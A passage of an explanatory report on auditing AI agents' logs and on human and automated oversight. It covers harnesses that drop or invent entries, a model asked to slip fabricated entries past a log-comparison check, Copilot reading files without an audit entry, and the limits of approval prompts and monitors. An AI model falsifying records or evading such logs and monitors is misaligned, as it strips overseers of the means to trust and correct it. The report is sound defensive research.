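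The gap matters if an auditor wants to know what the agent tried to do, though it is harmless for some purposes because the harness never carried out the refused calls. If a refused reply had contained a request for another customer's order, the model provider's servers would have received that request, but it would not appear in the harness's record. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an independent copy of the traffic and found 33 that would mislead a reader and gave no sign that anything was missing. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

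### Whether a careful reader can tell

An experienced auditor might notice that a log is inconsistent. To test this, Dai and colleagues had five programming harnesses work on 14 tasks, twice each, for at most seven minutes per run. The agents used Claude Sonnet 5 in all 140 runs. Three other models then examined the records and had to name the software fault that the agent was dealing with. Human volunteers did the same for one run of each task.

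In a separate test, the researchers copied 115 records and, in each copy, removed one entry, rewrote one, or added one for something that never happened. They refined these changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the copy side by side, could not pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. The examiners then saw originals and copies separately and had to say whether each record had been altered.

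| Reader | Named the fault from the record | Named the fault from the final code alone | Called an altered copy altered | Called a clean original altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 17% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 14% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 3% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | Not tested | 37% | 10% |

Every task contained a fault, so naming the fault has no false-alarm rate, and the fair comparison is with a reader who sees only the final code. By that standard, the records were very useful. The last two columns, which cover detecting altered records, are much less encouraging. Gemini caught most of the altered copies, but it also flagged two in five clean records as altered. The difference between its two rates is almost the same as Claude's, so it flagged more records without being better at telling altered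 ones from clean ones. The human panel caught fewer alterations than any of the models.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. Claude and DeepSeek read the records from the aider test, along with honest ones, and judged whether each was a faithful account of the run. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones, so it rejected honest records more often than incomplete ones.

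Claude flagged all 14 records containing the invented passage when asked whether they were faithful, but when asked only what had happened, it cited the passage as the agent's own report in all 14. An auditor who asks a model to summarise a log may therefore get a summary that presents a false entry as part of what happened.

The examiners also overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated. They had to quote the passages behind their answers and say which passages rested on more than the agent's own words. The researchers checked these claims by a lenient rule, which accepted even tool outputs recorded by the harness itself as corroboration. By this rule, 69% of Claude's citations were corroborated, compared with the 87% it had claimed. The figures were 41% for Gemini, which had claimed 96%, and 48% for DeepSeek, which had claimed 94%. Only 16 to 22% of the citations came from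 material that the harness had not written, namely the failing test and the final change to the code.

### A second record outside the harness

Neither a hash chain nor a careful reader can show that a record is true, so Dai and colleagues added a second record that the harness does not write. It covers the harness's calls to the model and its actions on its environment, because no harness can avoid either. One program sits between the harness and the model and copies every request and reply. Another logs every file change and every process that starts, along with the exit code that shows whether the process succeeded.

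They call this second record the ledger. It has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps its latest entry. These protections are useful here because someone other than the harness writes the ledger.

A program then compares the two records piece by piece, where a piece is one text by the model, one set of tool arguments or one tool output. A piece that appears only in the ledger shows that the harness left something out, while one that appears only in the harness's record shows that the harness invented or changed something. The check for invented or changed pieces needs a short list of exemptions, because harnesses legitimately write some text of their own, such as a notice that they did not carry out an action.

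The comparison has to run both ways. Checking only that the ledger's contents appear in the harness's record would miss the invented passage in the aider test, and checking only the reverse would miss SWE-agent's refused calls. The comparison is mechanical because examiner models that were simply given the ledger named the fault about as often as before, and the share of their evidence that was corroborated hardly changed.

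| Test | False entries or gaps reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered copies compared with their originals | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| Held-out records, read one at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
| New runs with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
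| Later runs of two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The third row shows how much the false alarm rate depends on the exemptions. The researchers wrote the comparison rules without using these held-out records, but they completed the list of exemptions after reading them. With only the exemptions named in advance, the program flagged 37 of the 115 clean records, about a third. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model. The copy of the model traffic therefore does not contain that output, and the program flagged it as invented. An operator who applied the method to an unfamiliar harness could expect similar false alarms at first.

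The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence, because the researchers set every rule and exemption before the first run. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean records. It reported omissions in some of the clean records, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those tool calls. To check that the rules were not simply too permissive, the researchers also compared clean records with the ledger of a different run, and the program flagged every one.

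### Attacks on the second record

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the comparison rules and the ledger and asked it to add fabrications that the program would miss. It failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text but succeeded in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from the record, because the program checked only whether the ledger contained that sentence somewhere. A one-line change that lets each piece in the ledger account for only one piece in the record stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. The stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness that had passed before.

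A harness can defeat the half of the ledger that copies the model traffic by sending the model the same false information that it writes in its own record. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any failing test result to a passing one before the model received it. The copied traffic then contained the false result, and a model that read the ledger accepted it as true. The other half of the ledger had logged that the test process ended with an error. It exposed the false result in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, and raised no alarm in 14 control runs. It showed only that the test had failed, because it did not store the test's output.

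The method assumes the operator is honest. The operator runs the system that keeps the ledger, so a retailer that wanted to deceive an auditor could rewrite both records to match. The only protection is a copy the operator cannot change. The researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs and found that they matched the ledger byte for byte. They checked only this provider, and a retailer with a zero-retention contract would have no such copy.

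The tests were also small compared with real deployments, covering five programming harnesses and 14 short tasks. Three of the harnesses, those sold or distributed as finished products, ran with every confirmation answered in advance, so those runs contain no decisions by a human approver. The comparison worked on short programming runs, but the tests did not measure how many false alarms it would raise in a customer-service system that runs all day.

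### Audita and Agent Flight Recorder

Two other designs from 2026 address disputes that follow an incident. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) is designed to divide responsibility when a group of agents or robots causes harm. Every agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it acted on, and commits to the effect it intends. A recorder stores the messages with delivery receipts and seals them in batches with Merkle trees. After an incident, a program discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome. It then reruns the events without the remaining messages to check whether the harm would still have occurred.

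The program expresses responsibility as a degree between 0 and 1:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is the smallest set of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm, and W is the set of other messages that the program has to hold fixed to show this. If either of two commands would have caused the harm alone, both must be removed to prevent it. X then has two members and W has none, so the agent that sent each command gets a degree of ½. An agent can have a high degree without being at fault, because a malicious agent may respond to its innocent message by causing harm and then cite that message as the reason. Du and Chen therefore find an agent culpable only if it also broke a rule that applied to it.

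For each tool call, *Agent Flight Recorder* stores the proposed action, the policy check, the approver and the prompt shown to the approver, the command that ran and its result, the source of the information, and the agent that delegated the task. It encrypts the contents so that an operator can disclose single entries, and publishes only hashes on a blockchain.

| | *Audita* | *Agent Flight Recorder* |
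|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Cut the error of a standard method for assigning responsibility to about a third on maths problems, recovered the planted responsibility in incidents modelled on robot accidents, and kept its verdict when somebody forged entries | Detected all edits, deletions, reorderings and forks in synthetic logs, with no false alarms, at a median cost of about 48 microseconds per event |
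| Assumed | A system that can be rerun exactly, no influence outside the recorded messages, and no stolen keys | At least one of three safeguards, such as a copy of the log on another computer |
| Only proposed | Use of its verdicts by insurers, regulators and courts | Special hardware to prove that every action went through the recorder |

*Agent Flight Recorder* provides little evidence from real agents. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed five SWE-agent runs, totaling 38 events, and used them only to measure the delay. They measured the fees for publishing hashes on a test network and projected a price of $2.30 per 100,000 events, but they did not build a version with an ordinary timestamping service for comparison. The detection results show that the cryptography works as expected, but they do not cover false or missing entries. Completeness is explicitly not one of the system's goals,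 and the log will not show actions that bypass the recorder.

*Audita* protects the log and also proves limits on what certain attackers can achieve. The proofs depend on the assumptions in the table, two of which the retailer would violate. First, its models run on a provider's servers, where an exact rerun may be impossible, and Du and Chen say their checks then become statistical. Second, Mr Hall's address reached the mail agent through a shared file, and Du and Chen acknowledge that an auditor who relies on the recorded messages cannot see influence through such a channel. The record would show that the orchestrator told the mail agent where to look, but not what the agent found there.

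Signatures and hashes alone would not have exposed aider's invented passage in either design. *Audita* treats a false message signed with a valid key as an authentic message from its signer. This helps in assigning blame, but the auditor must still find out that the message was false.

### Who observed the action, or only that it occurred

A second, independent record can show what reached an AI agent. The logging program in front of the model copies the full text of every request, and that text is the agent's context. If Mr Hall's order appears in a request from the mail agent, the mail agent received it, whatever the harness wrote in its own log. The copy can also show that an agent, such as the orchestrator, did not receive the order. With only the retailer's own log, an auditor would have to trust that the harness had logged every text it delivered. The copy would need a reliable label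 for the agent behind each request, since all of the retailer's agents call the model through the same harness.

The second record adds much less for the later stages of observing. It can prove that the mail agent wrote "I have checked the name on the order", but Dai and colleagues point out that witnessing a statement is different from witnessing what it describes. The citations in *Audita* are closer to evidence that an agent noticed a message, because an agent that cites a message attests that it acted on it. But a citation is still the agent's own statement, and a message may have influenced an agent that cites nothing.

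People are mostly outside the second record. A supervisor reads an approval screen, and an engineer may open a transcript on a laptop. Neither event is a call to the model, and the part of the ledger that covers the environment logs changes to files, not who reads them. In the retailer's case, the result would be as follows:

| Question | What the second record shows | What else the auditor needs |
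|---|---|---|
| Did the mail agent receive Mr Hall's order? | Yes, it is in a request to the model | Nothing |
| Did the orchestrator receive it? | No, none of its requests contains it | A reliable label for the agent behind each request |
| Did the supervisor's screen show Mr Hall's name? | Nothing | An independent copy of the displayed page |
| Did an engineer read the transcript? | Nothing | An access log that the engineers cannot change |
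| Did the delivery company receive the email? | At most that the harness tried to send it | A signed receipt from the delivery company |

The retailer could close part of this gap by placing another recorder between the harness and the approval screen to copy each page as the supervisor's browser received it. That would prove delivery to the supervisor, just as the copied requests prove delivery to an agent. *Agent Flight Recorder* has a field for the prompt shown to the approver, but its own recorder fills in that field, so an auditor would again have to rely on one party's record of what was on the screen.

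## What do the logs of deployed systems leave out?

Without an independent second record, an auditor must rely on what the operator's software logged. Some gaps in these logs are deliberate and documented, while others are faults discovered only because someone outside the vendor tested the log.

### Content that traces omit by default

By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out more than a model's input messages and standing instructions. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the model's output is also opt-in, as are the arguments and result of a tool call, and the query and the documents found when an agent searches a data source. The retailer's lookup might therefore leave an entry like this:

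```
operation:  execute_tool
tool:       get_order
call ID:    call_81
start:      09:57:10
end:        09:57:11
```

The log entry omits both the wrong digit and Mr Hall's order. An auditor who has only this entry is a partial observer of the lookup. A correct lookup would have left the same entry, so the auditor can't tell that anything went wrong.

Even when content recording is switched on, the trace may not hold the full text. The conventions allow software to truncate messages. They also let an operator install a function that changes the content before the software records it, for example to remove card numbers. The trace may then differ from what the model received. For retrieved documents, the conventions say that an entry should include at least an identifier and a relevance score, so it may identify a document without preserving its wording at the time.

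For production systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends storing message content elsewhere and putting only a reference to it in the trace. Engineers can then read the trace without reading customers' messages. But OpenTelemetry's conventions do not yet define how to write such a reference, and have only a "TODO" where the definition should be. An outside auditor would have to ask each operator how to find the text from the reference, and whether the text still exists.

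### Handoffs, retries and approvals

OpenTelemetry's conventions define eight names for operations, such as "chat", "execute_tool" and "invoke_agent", but none for a handoff, a retry or an approval. Another version of the conventions adds an entry for a whole workflow, but not for these three. An operator may invent its own name, such as "human_approval", but another company's software will probably not recognise it.

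Without such entries, an auditor has to guess what happened from the surrounding ones. After a handoff, one agent's entries stop and another's begin, but the log doesn't show how much of the conversation the second agent received. A retry looks like two separate calls. The supervisor's approval might appear only as a gap of almost four minutes between the mail agent's request to send the email and the email going out.

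Nian and colleagues write that retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs are often missing or poorly represented in traces. They cite other researchers for this and give no count, so it's hard to say how common each gap is. SWE-agent's missing calls show that a widely used harness can have such a gap.

### Tracing and logging in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, so its rules affect what both sides of a tool call can log. The changelog for the protocol's release of 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026) documents three standard fields, "traceparent", "tracestate" and "baggage", which carry tracing information with a request. If the retailer's harness sends a trace identifier with its call, and the tool's server passes it on to the database, all three systems can log the same identifier. Duraphe is therefore only partly right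 to write, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (30 September 2026), that the protocol lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging.

These fields only help to link records. The Model Context Protocol proposal for them sets their names and the format of their values, and describes what some software already did. It does not require anyone to send a trace identifier, and it does not define an audit record with the caller, the arguments and the result.

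The July release also deprecates the protocol's logging feature, which lets a server send log messages to the harness. The feature will keep working for at least a year, but a server may now send log messages only for requests that ask for them. Developers of new software should instead use OpenTelemetry or, for tools on the same machine, write to the standard error stream, a plain text output that is lost unless another program saves it. AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, welcomed the change in a post because it narrows what the protocol is responsible for. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means that an operator who wants the contents of tool calls has to rely on conventions that omit them by default.

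The same release removes several identifiers that an auditor could have used:

- **The session identifier.** A server used to be able to give each connection an identifier, which the harness then had to repeat in every request. Each request now stands alone, so that any copy of the server can answer it. A server that needs to connect several calls can issue its own identifier, which the model passes back as an argument. An auditor who wants to use this identifier needs the arguments in the log.
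- **The request identifier after a lost connection.** If the connection breaks before the answer arrives, the harness has to send the request again under a new identifier. The server's log may then show two lookups where the agent wanted one.
- **The identifier for some questions to the user.** A server may need the user to do something outside the harness, such as complete a form on a website. It used to give this step an identifier, and now has to devise its own if it wants to match the step with the call that follows.

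In their March 2026 roadmap, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol listed audit trails among the problems that companies run into, and said that most work on these problems would probably become optional extensions. WorkOS's *MCP's 2026 roadmap makes enterprise readiness a top priority* (2026) notes that the next roadmap, published in August, does not list audit trails among its deliverables. WorkOS sells login software and has an interest in such gaps. The August roadmap does prioritize agents' identities, which could help a tool's server log which agent called it.

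### Actions missing from Microsoft's audit logs

An operator may switch on every available log and still miss actions that the product fails to record. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files for its staff, should leave an entry in Microsoft's audit log when it opens a file. Zack Korman, technology chief at the security company Pistachio, reports in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* (2025) that on 4 July 2025 he found that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without leaving an entry.

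According to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*, Copilot normally links to the file it has used. If the user asked it to leave out the link, it still read and summarised the file, but the log stayed empty. An employee could do this to conceal their use of the file, or just to get a summary without links. Microsoft fixed the fault, but Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* reports that the company said it would not tell customers about it.

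The details come from Korman, although the fix supports his account. An auditor has to treat everyone who could have reached the file through Copilot before the fix as a possible observer. An auditor who doesn't know about the fault and assumes the log is complete will exclude anyone without an entry, so the missing notice may matter to a customer as much as the missing entries.

A second case is Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the software did not log certain administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. These actions concerned how agents were shared and published, how users logged in to them, and the agents' logging settings. If an unlogged action changed whom an agent was shared with, an auditor cannot tell from the log who could use that agent at the time. If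 it switched logging off, the auditor may see that the agent's entries stop but have no way to tell who stopped them.

### Records deleted before anyone asks

Other records are deleted before somebody needs them. If the retailer used Claude Code with its default settings, the transcripts would be deleted after 30 days. Ms Price might complain at once, but Mr Hall may not learn of the disclosure until a stranger turns up at his door months later.

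When a task runs on another company's server, there may be no agreed period for keeping the result. The Model Context Protocol lets a server accept a long task and return the result later. According to the protocol's March roadmap, this feature, then experimental, lacked rules for retrying a task after a temporary failure and for how long a server keeps the result of a finished task. A harness should therefore save its own copy of the result on arrival if it will be needed as evidence.

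An operator can suspend log deletion once it expects a dispute, but someone has to notice the incident first. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more likely its logs have already been deleted.

### Logs split between companies

When a run crosses companies, an auditor may be unable to combine their logs, even if each company keeps a good one. Nian and colleagues describe deployments in which each vendor holds only part of the trace. They add that people routinely copy agents' outputs into reports, emails and ticketing systems, which drop the record of where the text came from.

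Suppose the retailer's orchestrator asks a courier's agent to redirect a parcel to a new address, and the courier's agent passes the job to a depot run by a contractor. The address turns out to be wrong, and an auditor wants to know who saw it. The three logs might look like this:

| | Retailer | Courier | Depot contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier for the job | Run 318, step 6 | Task 90-A | Job 5521 |
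| Request arrives | Not applicable | 11:20:01 | 11:20:10 |
| Request leaves | 11:20:04 | 11:20:09 | Not applicable |
| Log kept for | 90 days | 30 days | 7 days |
| What the company will show the auditor | Everything | Entries about this parcel, without the names of its staff | Nothing, since it has no contract with the retailer |

The identifiers have nothing in common. The auditor can still match the entries if the retailer redirected only one parcel that morning, but would have to guess if it redirected fifty in the same minute. A shared trace identifier would solve the problem if all three companies passed it on and logged it. Companies may hesitate to do so, because an identifier that links records for an auditor also links them for everyone else who receives it. The Model Context Protocol's proposal for the tracing fields warns that they may contain such identifiers and leaves each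 developer to protect them.

The courier's log records the request as arriving three seconds before the retailer's log records it as sent. The auditor can still tell that the sending came first, because a request must be sent before it can arrive. But if an engineer at the retailer cancelled the job at 11:20:05 by the retailer's clock, and no message links the cancellation to the courier's entries, the auditor cannot tell whether the courier had already passed on the address.

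A complete record exists only until the first company deletes its part, which here happens after seven days, however long the retailer keeps its own log. After 30 days, only the retailer's request and the courier's reply remain, both in the retailer's log.

Confidentiality can be the hardest obstacle, because each company has good reasons for its terms. The courier protects its drivers, and the contractor may also handle parcels for the retailer's competitors. But the courier redacts the names of the people who saw the address, which are what the auditor is looking for. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe the same problem for a bank whose agents check the identity and credit history of new clients. Even if the bank is willing to pay for complete logs, several companies hold the data and do not share it.

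### The costs of logging everything

Complete logs are expensive for a reason that is easy to overlook. The harness sends the whole context to the model at every step, so a log of everything the model received contains the early messages again and again. Suppose that a run has *n* steps, that each adds *m* tokens, and that the harness drops nothing. The log then contains this many tokens:

*m* + 2*m* + … + *nm* = *m* · *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

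If each step of a 40-step run adds 1,000 tokens, logging the full context at every step stores 820,000 tokens, although the run produced only 40,000 tokens of new text. An operator can avoid most of this duplication by storing each message once and recording which messages were in the context at each step. The operator must then also store the harness's summaries.

Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical for a bank to log every model call, reasoning step and tool call. They recommend logging less detail and monitoring risky uses, such as checking loan applications, more closely than harmless ones, such as summarising meetings. They point to network security, where companies coped with growing traffic by sampling, for instance by logging one packet in a thousand.

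Sampling is good for estimating how often something happens but poor for finding out who saw a particular action. If the retailer kept one run in ten, it would have no record of nine in ten misdirected emails. Risk levels have a similar weakness, because the operator must assign them in advance. A question about where a parcel will arrive looks harmless, so the retailer would probably have assigned it the lowest level.

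A compromise is to keep a short entry for every call and the full text only for suspicious ones. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a similar approach in Anthropic's filters for harmful outputs, where a lightweight check covers all traffic and a more compute-intensive one covers only what the first flags. This cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%. For logs, the approach works only if the check detects the problem at the time. OpenTelemetry's conventions also allow software to send the full content to separate storage, even for runs that the trace leaves out.

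### The privacy case for logging less

A complete log of the retailer's agents would hold the addresses and orders of thousands of customers in one place, where anyone with access to the log could read them. Leaving this data out keeps it from leaking through the log. OpenTelemetry cites regulation and the need to separate technical data from customers' data as reasons for its default.

There are ways to protect customers without giving up the record, and they differ in what they leave for an auditor:

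- **Redaction** removes names and addresses before the software writes the entry. This protects customers well, but if every name becomes "[removed]", the auditor cannot see that the order belonged to someone other than Ms Price. It is better to replace each name with a consistent code. If the question came from customer 17 and the order belonged to customer 42, the mismatch is visible although neither name is.
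- **Field encryption** keeps the original text but makes it unreadable without a key. The engineers can work with the times and tool names, while a privacy officer holds the key to the addresses. If the operator destroys the key, the text is lost for the auditor too.
- **Limited access** keeps the text readable for a few people. It shortens the list of possible observers, provided that the system also logs when these people open the record.

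Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format for agents' traces that specifies from the start what operators log, who can read it and how long they keep it. Such a format could also help with runs that involve more than one company, because a courier has less reason to withhold its log entries if it knows how the retailer will store and protect them.

### What an auditor can conclude from an incomplete log

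An auditor can still answer some questions from an incomplete log. *Policy Auditing over Incomplete Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm called "reduce", which checks as much of a rule as the log allows and returns the rest as a new, shorter rule called the residual. When more evidence turns up, the auditor runs the algorithm again on the residual.

Suppose the retailer has this rule for emails that contain an address. A person must have had the complete text on screen before the email went out, and the address must either be the recipient's own or belong to someone who consented to its disclosure. In symbols:

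For every email *e*: sent(*e*) → shown(*e*) ∧ (own(*e*) ∨ consent(*e*))

The log contains two such emails. Email A went to a customer with that customer's own address, and email B is the one to Ms Price:

| | Sent | Complete text shown | Recipient's own address | Owner consented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not recorded |
| Email B | Yes | Not recorded | No | Not recorded |

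The algorithm goes through the emails as follows:

1. Email A complies. The text was on screen and the address was the recipient's own, so consent is irrelevant and A drops out.
2. For email B, the address was not the recipient's own, so only consent could justify the disclosure. The log does not settle consent or the display, and both stay in the residual.
3. The log may be missing other emails. The algorithm therefore keeps the original rule for every email except A and B.

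The residual is:

shown(B) ∧ consent(B) ∧ (the rule for every email other than A and B)

This tells the auditor what to look for next. If Mr Hall says he never consented, and the auditor believes him, the residual is false and the retailer broke the rule, whatever was on the supervisor's screen. Under Nian and colleagues' definition, the rule would remain undecidable as long as the displayed text was missing, so "reduce" lets the auditor conclude more from the same evidence.

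If the evidence of a violation is true, no further record can undo it. Compliance is harder to establish. Even if Mr Hall had consented and the supervisor had seen the whole email, the auditor could establish compliance only for what the log recorded. The third part of the residual would remain open until the auditor had reason to believe that no emails were missing.

Similarly, one reliable log entry is enough to prove that the mail agent received Mr Hall's order, and later evidence can only add to the list of observers. But a single new record could refute the claim that nobody else received it, because that claim covers every party and every channel.

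Garg, Jia and Datta showed that their logic can express all 84 disclosure clauses in the privacy rule of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and tested the algorithm on simulated logs. Some of these clauses depend on what a person believed or intended, and such questions stay in the residual for a human auditor to decide. A rule that requires the supervisor to have noticed the address would also leave that question to the auditor.

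### Recovering the author from the text

If the log is missing, the agents' output may still contain evidence of which agent wrote each part. Implicit execution tracing hides a mark in the text while a model generates it. A model chooses each token from several likely candidates, and the method slightly shifts these choices according to a secret key for each agent. An auditor who has the keys can run a program that slides a window over the text, calculates how well each agent's key fits, and looks for the points where the best fit changes from one agent to another.

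Nian and colleagues tested the method on groups of four to six agents connected in a chain, a star or a tree. It assigned 81.8 to 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. The passages it identified had an overlap score of 0.814 to 0.843 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. When the testers removed all agent identifiers, the method's "agent-level attribution" was only 21.51 to 24.45%, compared with 0 to 4.17% for other methods.

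The figures on either side of this large drop may not measure the same thing, since one set counts tokens and the other refers to agents. It's also unclear how good the lower figure is. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25% of the time, so if the measure simply counted correct guesses, the method would do no better than chance. The other methods score even lower, which suggests that the measure is stricter. Either way, a method that is right in about a quarter of cases cannot support a finding against a particular agent. The method and *Auditable Agents* share a lead author, so independent tests would be valuable.

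Whoever runs the model has to add the marks during generation, so the retailer would have to arrange this with its model provider before the incident. Marking also requires the model to have some choice of wording. An agent copying Mr Hall's address has almost no choice of tokens, so the most sensitive part of the email would carry little or no mark.

A more basic limit is that the method recovers who wrote a passage but not who read it, so it can't show who observed an action. An auditor could learn that the mail agent wrote the reply to Ms Price but not who else read it, because the text would be the same even if the supervisor, an engineer and three other agents had all seen it. Nian and colleagues also say that the method recovers the order of the passages in the final text but not which agents communicated with each other.

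### The models' assumptions and real logs

The formal models of observation make assumptions that an auditor would have to confirm from the log. The table pairs each assumption with an omission that prevents the auditor from confirming it.

| Assumption | Omission in practice | What the auditor cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| A designer specifies who can observe each action | Copilot Studio did not log certain changes to how agents were shared | Who had access at the time |
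| Observers know one another's status | OpenTelemetry has no standard entry for a handoff or an approval | Whether one party knew what another had received |
| No message gets lost | After a lost connection, the Model Context Protocol requires a new request identifier | Whether two requests in a server's log were one intended action or two |
| Memory is perfect | Traces omit the model's input by default | What an agent still had in its context at a given step |
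| Inference is unlimited | Traces omit retrieved documents by default, or may hold only their identifiers | Which facts a party had to reason from |
| There are no hidden channels | Microsoft 365 Copilot could return a file's contents without an entry in the audit log | Who had read the file |
| Reports are true | Traces omit the results of tool calls by default | Whether "order found" referred to the right order |
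| All parties count the same steps | Companies use their own clocks and identifiers | Which of two events came first, if no message connects them |

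## Does a person with access notice what an agent did?

Even if the retailer's log had no gaps and proved that the complete email to Ms Price was on the supervisor's screen before the approval, the supervisor might not have read the address. The formal models leave this problem out, because a full observer in mA+ learns an action's result the moment it happens. Researchers can test how often people notice what they are shown, and the best test from 2026 found a low rate.

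### Prompts that people approve

By default, Claude Code asks users for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, though Anthropic began to change this default in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the prompts probably concern safe commands that a careful reader would also approve, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with only 3% of individual requests. Someone who rejects a plan has probably read some of it, but attention may not explain the whole difference, because a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

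Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts or none. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. It also found that 62% of users had used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). In an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, Claude Code ran without any manual approval in about 20% of new users' sessions, and the share rose with experience, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports. The data covered interactive use by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the rise may reflect people choosing the setting they prefer.

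An auditor can interpret the log more easily when a user has switched approval off, because it shows that nobody reviewed the actions one by one. A user who clicks through forty prompts without reading them leaves forty entries that look like reviews. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this inattention "approval fatigue".

To measure whether people notice what an agent does, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

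This is much better evidence than the 97%, because every tester saw a command that a careful reader should have refused. A tester who approved it may still have read it and failed to see the danger, so the result doesn't separate noticing from understanding. The fall during the session suggests that testers paid less attention, because people don't forget within an hour or two which commands are dangerous. However, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, which it published to support replacing most prompts with an automated check.

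### What a recorded approval proves

A recorded approval proves that somebody clicked, but it is weak evidence that the command was safe. If users approve 97% of safe commands and, like the testers, 86.4% of dangerous ones, then by Bayes' rule an approval multiplies the odds that a command was safe by 0.97 / 0.864, or about 1.12. If one command in 100 is dangerous, then about one in 112 approved commands is dangerous. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different groups of people, but users would have to be far more selective for their approvals to be useful as evidence.

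An agent's action can go ahead because a person approved it, because that person had earlier selected "don't ask again", or because an automated check let it through. If the log records all three as "approved", an auditor can't tell whether anyone had the action on screen.

Timing can help show that someone did not read a message. In the retailer's log, the approval screen opened at 09:59:40 and the supervisor approved the email at 10:01:52. That is long enough to read an email, but the supervisor may have spent the two minutes on the phone. If the approval had come after one second, an auditor could be almost certain that the supervisor had not read the whole email.

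A response that depends on the content is stronger evidence for people, as it is for agents. The retailer could show the supervisor the order beside the email and require them to type the customer's name from each. This would be tedious for every email, so the retailer would probably reserve it for those that contain an address. It could also plant a known mismatch now and then, as the vendor did, to measure how often its supervisors catch such errors. That would not show whether anyone had read the email to Ms Price.

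### How much agent activity people review

Reading more carefully is not enough when users have too much to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. AI developers have the same difficulty with the agents they use to write code, and some have published figures on how they deal with it.

At OpenAI, a model checks agents' activity before staff do. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), OpenAI says that this monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that the review comes about 30 minutes later. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in its first five months the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories (complete sequences of an agent's steps), and no real conversation reached the highest level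 of severity. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert and went to staff for review. Many of these came from tests in which employees had deliberately provoked misbehaviour.

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, and one conversation corresponds to one trajectory, at most one trajectory in 20,000 reached a person as a moderate alert. There were about seven such alerts a day. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week, after several layers of automated monitoring. Someone who reads a summary may learn that an agent did something suspicious without seeing its tool calls, and would then be a partial observer of those calls.

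The delay before a review matters as much as the share of actions reviewed. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI found that a risk score can arrive after engineers have merged the agent's code into the shared codebase, according to Help Net Security. In the retailer's case, less than five minutes passed between the lookup and the email. A review 30 minutes later could at best have let the retailer warn Mr Hall.

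OpenAI says that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. How much this proves depends on the number of reports. If there were only ten, a monitor that misses a quarter of misbehaviour would still have caught all ten about 6% of the time. With 300 reports, a miss rate above 1% would be unlikely. Both calculations treat the reports as a random sample of misbehaviour, but employees can report only what they notice. Cases that are hard for both employees and the monitor to detect would be missing from both the reports and the monitor's flags.

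A person who does receive a case may not judge it independently. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers point out that an agent submits its code with its own explanation of what it did and why, and that reviewers tend to accept the stated intent. This weakness is plausible, but the researchers worked from public disclosures and hazard-analysis methods from industries such as aviation, and did not measure how often reviewers go wrong.

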